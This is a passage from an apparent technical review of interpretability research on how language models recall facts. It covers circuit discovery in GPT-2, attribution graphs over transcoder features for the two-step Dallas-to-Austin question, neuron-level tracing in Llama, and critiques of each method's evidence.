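Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but its circuits were at least as faithful on all six tasks. On the task that required recalling a fact, with prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at sizes below 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Neither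 method was reliable on every task. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while true patching scores gave circuits above 0.8.

### From "France" to "French"

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. L14H7 means head 7 in layer 14, counting from 0. Yao and colleagues interpreted the nodes in their circuit for France by converting each node's output into scores for words. Two kinds of head stood out, mover heads and relation heads, which roughly match Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads and relation heads. A mover head brings information from the subject to the last position.

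For the prompt about France, they give the following account:

1. Relation head L7H14 promotes the names of languages, such as "Arabic". It is the main influence on L14H7, and may act as a signal that switches it on.
2. Relation head L14H13 promotes "language" and "Language".
3. Mover head L14H7 reads from "France". Its output already favours "French", and it has a direct edge to the model's output.
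4. MLP17, the MLP layer in layer 17, receives input from L14H13, L14H7 and a third head, L15H0. After this layer, "French" ranks first in the residual stream at the last position.
5. Later heads, including relation head L18H14 and mover head L20H6, raise its probability further.

Researchers disagree about where the model turns the country into its language, and step 3 bears on this question. Some had proposed that a mover head copies "France" to the last position and an MLP layer then maps it to "French". Yao and colleagues argue that the head extracts "French" directly, since its output contains that word and "France" has almost no probability at the last position. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' account. But the low probability of "France" is weak evidence that the country's identity is absent, because the model could represent it without raising the word's score. L14H7 also feeds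 MLP17, so direct extraction and MLP mapping could both contribute.

Yao and colleagues also tested the heads' roles by removing them. When they removed the mover head, the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" went up, as we would expect if that head supplies the country and other parts of the model supply the idea of a language. When they removed the relation head, words like "a" and "that" became more likely instead, which fits a head that steers the model towards languages. Removing a head gives stronger evidence of its role than looking at which words its output seems to favour, though these results come from one prompt.

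The circuit is much coarser than the step-by-step account of it. Its nodes are whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, not separated by token position. An MLP layer that enriches the subject at "France" and does something else at "is" counts as one node, so the circuit's edges can't show at which word a step takes place. That information comes from separate analyses of attention patterns and residual streams.

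The circuit also doesn't show individual neurons. MLP17 contains 4,096 of them, and the account doesn't identify which ones respond to the two heads or which promote "French". They could well include a knowledge neuron found by Dai and colleagues' method. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a finer level of detail may be necessary, and that they don't know why the components become active. Their circuit shows the connections that were missing from the knowledge-neuron explanation, but not the detail within each layer.

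### How well the circuits answer by themselves

Yao and colleagues built a circuit for each of 14 relations and tested it with everything else in the model set to zero. They counted a success if the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most probable. They built each circuit from facts that the model mostly got right by this standard, then tested it on other facts with the same relation. The table shows the results for five relations and the overall average.

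| Relation | Edges in circuit | Facts used to build it, circuit | Held-out facts, full model | Held-out facts, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
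| Average of all 14 | 334 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The full model averaged 0.98 on the facts used to build the circuits, so the circuits kept about three quarters of its performance. Random circuits of the same size scored 0 on the held-out facts.

The circuits are very small. Yao and colleagues describe them as less than 10% of the graph, but their edge counts suggest a much lower figure. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) count 231,877 edges in GPT-2 medium, with three separate inputs for each attention head. Counting only one input per head still leaves about 81,000 edges, and the largest of Yao and colleagues' circuits, with 573, has 0.7% of them. Ou and colleagues kept 20,000 edges in the same model to recover at least 70% of its performance. Although they used different facts, a different measure and a different kind of ablation, a gap this large makes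 it hard to say how much of the model is needed to recall a fact.

On held-out facts, the circuits averaged 0.47 and the model 0.44, but there were large differences in both directions on individual relations. The circuits did better on five relations, worse on four and the same on five. Yao and colleagues suggest that when a circuit does better, other components may have been adding noise that hurt the model's performance. Some improvement is expected, because the search deletes edges that work against the correct answer. But a circuit that answers 75% of questions when the model answers 16% does not reproduce the model's behaviour on those questions.

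Being in the top ten is also a lenient standard, especially when a relation has few common answers. A circuit that promoted English, French, Spanish, Arabic and six other widely spoken languages for every country would get many of the language questions right without using the country. The comparison with random circuits does not rule this out, because a random set of edges may not carry information from the prompt to the output. A better control would keep the circuit intact, replace the country's name, and check whether the right language still ranks above the wrong one.

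Both the model and the circuit scored 0.00 on the held-out capital cities, so there was no recall for the circuit to reproduce, and the perfect score on the other capitals may not extend to new ones. The 0.00 is also puzzling, because another table in the same paper lists all 24 of the dataset's capitals among GPT-2 medium's top ten predictions. The table lists all 24 country languages there too, although the full model scored only 0.16 on the languages it was tested on. The samples were also very small. If half of the 24 language facts were held out, a score of 0.75 means nine correct answers. A clearer test would use only held-out facts that the full model knows.

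### A circuit for a question or for a fact

The detailed account of France describes a circuit for a single prompt, while each score in the table is for a circuit built from many facts. A circuit that works for France, Brazil and Egypt has to contain what those questions share. It may be a general route for retrieving a country's language, with the individual languages stored in the weights of the layers along it.

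The reuse of attention heads across circuits supports this interpretation. L7H14 appears in the circuits for official languages and official currencies, so its role can't be specific to French. L21H12 appears in the circuits for a city's country, a country's language and the birthplace that a name suggests. Many of the same components are also involved when the question is reversed. For superheroes and the people behind them, Yao and colleagues found that about 70% of nodes overlapped between the two directions, and that the active mover heads were identical.

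Hanna and colleagues tested such sharing more directly by running one task's circuit on another task. The circuits for going from a capital to its country and from a country to its capital were highly faithful to each other's tasks. More surprisingly, a circuit for naming an object's category, found with prompts such as "diamonds, and other", reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-to-country task. The capital-to-country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which may explain the difference, but its result shows that a circuit found using one type of fact can also handle another.

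A circuit built from many examples can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separate circuits for these two tasks largely failed on each other's prompts, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. A single circuit built from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as well as or better than the separate circuits. A circuit for a single relation could also combine mechanisms. For example, a model might get from France to "French" partly through the similarity of the words, which would not help it get from Brazil to "Portuguese". A high faithfulness score would not reveal that the circuit contained both methods. Repeated searches can also return different circuits for the same task.

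### A wrong answer and a worked example

Yao and colleagues also used circuits to investigate hallucination, in which a model confidently gives false answers. Their main example is "The official currency of Malaysia is called", which GPT-2 medium continues with "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both words gain strength in the residual stream before layer 15, where mover head L15H10 extracts "Malaysian". "Ringgit" moves up the ranking again in layers 20 to 22, but not to the top.

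From this and similar cases, they conclude that hallucinations occur when a circuit has no effective mover head or when the mover head selects the wrong information. Their account of where the answer goes wrong in the Malaysian example is at least plausible. The example also shows that a model can contain information about the correct answer and still answer incorrectly, which a score for the final answer alone would miss.

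But a head that promotes "Malaysian" doesn't necessarily cause the error. L15H10 might promote that word for every prompt about Malaysia, like the subject heads in Chughtai and colleagues' study. The error would then come from the relation heads or MLP layers that fail to favour currencies. Removing L15H10, or replacing its output with the output it produces on a prompt the model answers correctly, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model still didn't predict "Ringgit", the head would not be the whole cause.

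The experiment on learning from examples has a better control. Adding a worked example to a prompt, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller", brought new attention heads into the circuit. These heads mostly attended to the example. Removing them lowered the model's performance on comparatives from 62.24 to 32.55, while removing random heads lowered it only to 58.18. On people's occupations, performance fell from 35.17 to 23.27 when these heads were removed, and to 31.60 when random heads were removed. So the circuit included heads that the model used, at least when the answer depended partly on text in the prompt.

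### How the circuits form during training

If a circuit is a shared route for many facts, a model might learn the route and the facts at different times. Ou and colleagues studied this by further training four small models on biographies of 50,000 people, which gave each person's city, employer, university, field of study and date of birth. Most of the people were invented, and the rest were celebrities with made-up details. They used EAP-IG to find circuits at successive points in the training.

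To measure how concentrated a circuit was, they divided each edge's absolute score by the total to get a share P(e), then calculated the entropy

H = −Σₑ P(e) log P(e)

A circuit of two equally important edges has an entropy of 0.69. If one edge has 90% of the importance, the entropy is 0.33. During training, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly in all four models. Ou and colleagues call these two periods formation and optimisation. The slowdown came after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 small and four in GPT-2 medium, but after only one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, so the evidence for a separate formation period is weaker in those two.

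As the circuits formed in the GPT-2 models, mover heads went from almost none to a stable share of the circuit, mainly in the middle and later layers, while relation heads became less common. The circuits' accuracy then kept improving although their structure changed little. Ou and colleagues infer that the later layers first learn to extract an attribute and that the earlier layers then build better representations of the people. The evidence for the second inference is less direct, because it comes from the improvement in accuracy and the answer appearing in earlier layers rather than from an intervention in the early MLP layers.

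The researchers found better evidence that the connections matter by taking the list of edges from one point in training and applying it to GPT-2 small at other points. While the circuit was forming, the choice of list made no difference. By the end of training, lists from after the change performed 54% better on average than lists from before it.

They also compared circuits found using rare facts with circuits found using common ones. The circuits performed about equally well when tested on the same facts. How often the test facts appeared in the training data mattered much more, and every circuit did worse on rare facts. This is what we would expect if the model uses the same circuit for facts of the same type but stores some of them better than others.

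Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning by experiment. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the other also saw the same facts in four other forms, including questions. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Both copies recalled the new capitals almost perfectly when the prompt was a statement. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

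The second copy must have learned how to answer such prompts before it learned the facts. Earlier training on currencies instead of capitals worked nearly as well, giving 90.0% correct answers on this form. Training the first copy on the new facts for four times as long didn't help.

The researchers then located the difference at the last position of the prompt. When they replaced the first copy's state there with its state from a statement about the same fact, its accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The same replacement at the country's name had no effect. The stored fact was therefore available, but the model failed to process the request correctly. A circuit found from statements alone could miss this failure because it would look complete on every statement.

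These experiments concern new facts added to small models. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary training, using 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and 160 facts, including the official language of France. It traced contributions backwards from each predicted token and kept those above a threshold. This method needs little enough compute to use on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't test what happens when a component is missing.

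The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. At first, nearly all of them contributed to many kinds of token. Later, more heads were active only when the model produced answers for a particular relation or fact. The fact-specific heads changed roles most often, with a 48% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next, compared with 95% for general heads.

Some of that turnover may come from the definition of a relation-specific head, which was a head active for more than 10% of a relation's answers. With 14 facts about official languages, each with a one-token answer, a head active for two answers would count as relation-specific, while a head active for only one would count as fact-specific. A small change on a single prompt could change a head's label, so the low figure does not show that the model keeps moving a fact from head to head.

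The MLP layers looked much more stable. All 32 were active throughout, and most kept a general role, although many shifted towards particular relations around when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this apparent stability may come from treating a whole layer as one unit and from using a higher threshold for MLP layers. Thousands of neurons within a layer could change roles while the layer remained active for every fact.

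## "Dallas, Texas, Austin": a two-step recall traced through features and through neurons

In Yao and colleagues' circuits, each MLP layer is a single node, so the circuits don't show the thousands of neurons inside it. Two later projects traced a recall through much smaller units. Both used a question that takes two facts to answer, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, and they call Texas, which the question never mentions, the bridge entity.

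The question is a good test of how a model uses a fact, because answering it in two steps requires the model to use the result of one recall as the subject of another. A model might instead skip Texas if Dallas and Austin appeared together often enough in its training text for it to memorise a direct link.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the question through learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Arora and colleagues traced it through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

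### A substitute for the MLP layers

The Anthropic team expected neurons to be polysemantic, so it trained a substitute for them, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A transcoder is a separate network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output using rarely active units called features. Like a neuron, a feature detects a pattern and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, but training encourages it to respond to one recognisable thing. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

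Let xₗ be the residual stream that enters MLP layer l, and let aₗ list the activity of the features that read from it. Then

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ a₁ + D₂,ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ aₗ

Eₗ contains the patterns that the features detect, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. D₁,ₗ contains the vectors that the features of layer 1 add to the output of MLP layer l, and so on for the features of other layers. ŷₗ is the transcoder's estimate of the output of MLP layer l. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, plus a penalty for active features.

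The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide part of what the model does. Here it omits an interaction that appears in the longer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer.

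The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its estimates have a normalised error of 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers at once with their largest transcoder. The most probable next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original model got wrong or was very confident about.

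### Building and pruning the graph

The substitute is inexact, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the substitute's estimate. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each position) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original model's output, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the features are right.

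With so much fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activity of s, and w(s → t) is the amount that one unit of this activity adds to the input of t. The effect can travel through the residual stream or through attention heads, but not through other features. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its total input. This weighted graph for a single prompt is an attribution graph.

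A feature can combine two pieces of information. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" activates only when its input exceeds 4. It receives 2 from features for Texas and 3 from features that promote capital cities. Neither contribution alone would activate it, but their sum of 5 does.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the sums over all paths are

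B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so they group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

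### The path through Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. Both routes lead to a group labelled "say Austin". The model also seems to use a shortcut that does not depend on the two-step path.

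The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them, then inhibited one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to continue with words that were not capitals.

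A swap provided better evidence. The team traced a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because damaging the Texas features alone could have produced many other wrong answers, the switch to California's capital suggests that later parts of the model take a state as input and return its capital, whichever city the prompt mentions.

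Some other swaps needed a stronger injection, mostly when the replacement was not a US state. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the new features would have had the same effect at their usual strength. The method also fixes the attention patterns during an intervention and holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so effects on features before that point agree with the graph automatically. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

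For comparison, Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to trace how the 18-layer model recalls a one-step fact. One path led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing the start of either path greatly reduced support for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that separate contributions add up to the right answer.

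The Jordan graph also contains a feature in layer 1 that already responds to "Michael" followed by "Jordan". In the athletes study, Nanda and colleagues could not explain how a different model's neurons combined the two names. A transcoder feature like this one does not explain how neurons combine them either, because it stands in for the combined effect of many neurons. The feature's group also includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

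### Error nodes and the replacement score

An error node affects other nodes but has no incoming edges, so tracing the graph backwards stops when it reaches one. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on such nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. The graph completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or words, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. It is unrelated to completeness as the term is used for circuits, and its best value is 1.

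Imagine a graph with one chain, from the word "Dallas" to Texas features, then to "say Austin" features, then to the output. The Texas features get 80% of their input from the word and 20% from error nodes. The "say Austin" features get 75% from the Texas features and 25% from error nodes, and the output depends on "say Austin" alone. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is

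(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.85

The replacement score falls with each extra step because the errors at each step multiply, so a two-step recall is harder to explain fully than a direct association.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' representative graphs, from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. For two circuits that name capitals, the post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gives averages of 0.53 and 0.83 for subgraphs of grouped features. The replacement score of 0.53 means that nearly half of the influence in those subgraphs starts from something other than a word in the prompt. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report higher scores of about 0.8 and 0.95, but for two small models, GPT-2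 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Even a perfect score would not show that the transcoder works the way the model does, because two networks can compute the same output differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The path from Dallas to Austin crosses many layers, and the team carried out the swap in the original model, so the swap is better evidence for the path than the graph is.

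The graph also omits inactive features, which matters for factual recall. The team found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names that switch them off. When the familiar-name features are active, the "can't answer" features are off and so do not appear in the graph, although the model answers partly because they are off.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the Dallas prompt as one of the successes.

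### Attention patterns

An attention head's output depends on which positions it reads and what it copies from them. An attribution graph explains only the copying, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues show what this can leave out with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the year listed there, as correct.

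On the Dallas prompt, a graph can show that information about Texas reaches the last word, but not why the attention heads at that word read from the position that holds it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui found that changing the relation in a prompt strongly affects which heads read the subject. Because the graph keeps attention patterns fixed, it doesn't show this influence of the question.

In principle, attribution can extend to the patterns. The score that a head gives to a position is

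score = xᵀ M z

where x is the state at the position that reads, z is the state at the position it might read from, and M is a matrix belonging to the head. If x and z are both sums of feature vectors, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of features. With 200 active features at each position, that makes 40,000 terms for one head and one pair of words. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that learned, interpretable substitutes for attention layers could make this manageable.

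Later work has gone in both directions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) explains attention through pairs of features. *Bridging the Attention Gap* (Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the replacement model to the attention layers, so that interpretable attention units can appear in the graph beside the MLP features. Draye and colleagues still fix the attention patterns in their open-source software, though they name attention as an important next step.

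### Tracing the neurons themselves

Arora and colleagues asked whether the transcoder was necessary. Their circuits were much smaller when they used neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers, than when they used the layers' outputs, and they attribute this to the architecture. After the nonlinearity, the down-projection matrix multiplies each neuron's activity by its output vector and adds up the results. As with the output of an attention head, one could mix the numbers in that sum and adjust other weights to compensate, so no single number has a special role. The neurons' activities can't be mixed in this way because each neuron has its own nonlinearity.

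To score a neuron's influence, the team uses a rule called RelP. For neuron i with activity aᵢ, the score is

scoreᵢ = aᵢ × ∂m/∂aᵢ

where m is a sum of logits or a difference between two of them. Using logits avoids the distortion that the softmax function caused in Dai and colleagues' scores. What distinguishes RelP is the way it computes the gradient. It treats the model as linear around the prompt by fixing the normalisation factors, the attention patterns and part of each neuron's nonlinearity.

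Llama's neurons use a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies an input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28 this number is 0.22, so the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is 0, so an ordinary gradient would give no credit to anything that produced the input. RelP instead treats 0.22 as a fixed multiplier, so it passes back the full −0.28.

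Each of these neurons also multiplies two signals that depend on the input. If the signals are 2 and 3, the neuron's activity is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient credits each with the whole 6, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves both credits so they add up to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in the team's experiments.

With these scores, the team found the near-perfect circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement described in the first section. For each task, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They also used integrated gradients to find a larger circuit of 500 neurons, and examined what its neurons did in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The top neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular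 or plural. Those at "cars", just before the verb, were mostly in the last layers and dealt with the verb's form.

The faithfulness test keeps the attention heads running as normal, so it doesn't show how much they contribute. RelP's advantage may also be specific to fine-grained units. When the nodes were whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08 on five tasks from the benchmark *MIB*, where 0 is best.

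To turn the neurons into a circuit, Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between them. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t,

weight(s → t) = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

flow(s → t) = [weight(s → t) / aₜ] × scoreₜ

The weight estimates how much of the target's activity comes from the source, and the flow converts this into a contribution to the output. For example, if a neuron that promotes "Austin" has an activity of 4 and a score of 6, and a Texas neuron supplies 1 of the 4, the flow between them is 1/4 × 6 = 1.5. The gradient does not pass through the MLP layers in between, so an edge represents a direct effect. A version that included indirect effects did worse.

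The team began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for the agreement tasks and kept only the strongest edges between them. About 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness of more than 80%. The team describes this as 10% of the candidate edges, but 1,000 neurons can form only about 500,000 pairs, which would make it 20%. Either way, the edges are much less sparse than the neurons. The list of 200 neurons looks compact partly because the test of those neurons leaves every edge between them in place.

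### The 23 neurons behind "Austin"

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced backwards from the five highest logits. After excluding 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset they studied, they kept the 257 whose scores were at least 0.5% of the logits' sum. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups.

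| Group | Neurons | Layers (of 0 to 31) | Top answer changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The groups match the categories found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the team calls striking because the model and units are different. But people who knew the earlier result picked these neurons by their descriptions, so some agreement was likely. The labels also fit some neurons only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons scored high enough to be in the circuit but are not in the diagram.

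Steering the neurons gives better evidence than labeling them. For each group, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activity by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the new top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, much as inhibiting the Dallas features did in Haiku. The "state" group may still contribute something, because steering can change an answer's probability without changing the top answer. As with the entity cells, a multiplier far from 1 can make a small contribution look important.

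A test of a single neuron avoids most of these problems. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activity between 0 and 2 times the normal value, a modest range that never reverses the neuron's effect, on all 50 of their questions, one for each state. In most cases they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron evidently plays the same role for many facts. The wrong answer is the bridge entity, a word that the question does not contain, which supports the idea that the model works out the state on the way to its capital.

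### Grouping without hand-picking

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate sorting a list of neurons into labelled groups. Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the text that activates it most and the words that its output vector promotes. They found that this misses much of what neurons do. Beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron was active. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time. A neuron's role therefore depends on what attention heads bring to it and where they carry its output.

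ADAG describes each neuron by two profiles for every prompt. The input profile estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. If two neurons have an input similarity of a and an output similarity of b, their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

2ab / (a + b)

with negative values counted as 0. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but promote different answers thus stay apart. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups from the average similarity over all prompts, and language models write and score a description for each group.

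On the hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions predicted the input profiles about as well as a human expert's did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted the output profiles better than the expert's, with 0.81 against 0.65. The groups themselves are not clearly separated. With 64 groups, a number the researchers set by hand, the silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means that groups are well separated and 0 means that their members lie on the border with another group.

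Most of the 64 groups had little effect on the answer when ablated. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", which could be the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. These are ordinary ablations, so the doubts about strong multipliers don't apply. But the label "Dallas Texas" covers both the city and the state, so ablating the group can't show whether the model goes from one to the other.

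A simpler approach is to have a language model group the units based on their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with ordinary transcoders. They used 100 questions of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. The method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases, at about five cents per graph, whereas grouping by hand can take one or two hours. Setting that group to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling its activity raised it, so the path through a bridge entity is not specific to Dallas.

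Patel and colleagues also show that a tidy set of groups can be misleading. On addition problems, where earlier work had found separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had a name that referred to any such mechanism. Most named a digit or symbol in the prompt. Yet the groups did well on automatic tests of interpretability. In one, a language model picked the member of a group out of ten features 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Such tests measure whether the members of a group belong together, so a high score doesn't show that the groups explain the computation.

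### Features and neurons compared

Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma-2-2B's neurons. It grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because each neuron graph had about 148 units and each feature graph about 45, and the extra units were probably less influential and harder to label. The procedure grouped slightly more neurons than features per graph, 32 compared with 27.

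Ameisen and colleagues had also compared transcoder features with neurons, and transcoders did substantially better on all their measures. But in their neuron graph, they set every neuron below a certain level of activity to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison would apply the same gradient-based tracing to the full set of neurons.

The strongest argument for neurons is that they are the model's own parts. A neuron graph has no error nodes and needs no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Draye and colleagues trained one for a 1-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight such GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Researchers have to repeat this kind of training for every new model.

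Learned features also do not solve the problem of different wordings. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. A feature that promotes "Austin" on one prompt may likewise be inactive on a paraphrase, as Chen and colleagues found for many knowledge neurons.

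Both kinds of circuit are hard to interpret because they are large. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that circuits from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts. Arora and colleagues say that their own neuron circuits, when reasonably comprehensive, are too large for a person to interpret easily. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed when it assigns scores, so using neurons instead of transcoder features does not explain why a head reads from "Dallas".

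The best measurements of neuron circuits also come from grammar tasks. In the agreement tasks, the sentence contains the subject that determines the verb, but in the Dallas question the model has to supply both Texas and Austin from memory. The main evidence for the Dallas question is that steering small groups of neurons changes the answer in the expected direction. This shows that those neurons influence the answer, but not that they are enough to produce it. A more direct test would set every MLP neuron outside the 257 to its average activity and check whether the model still answers "Austin", then repeat this with only the 23 neurons in the diagram left unchanged.

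## "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel": several layer paths to one answer

The graphs for the Dallas question show how a model reached "Austin" on one prompt, but not whether it could have reached it another way. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for alternative routes to answers that need only one fact. They studied the stage of recall in which a model adds information about a subject at the position of the subject's name. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they asked which layers have to process "Angela Merkel" before the model can answer "German".

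The unit of analysis is a whole layer, including its attention heads and MLP, acting on the tokens of the name. The results can show that layer 4 has to process the name, but not which of its thousands of neurons matter.

### Locking and isolating layers

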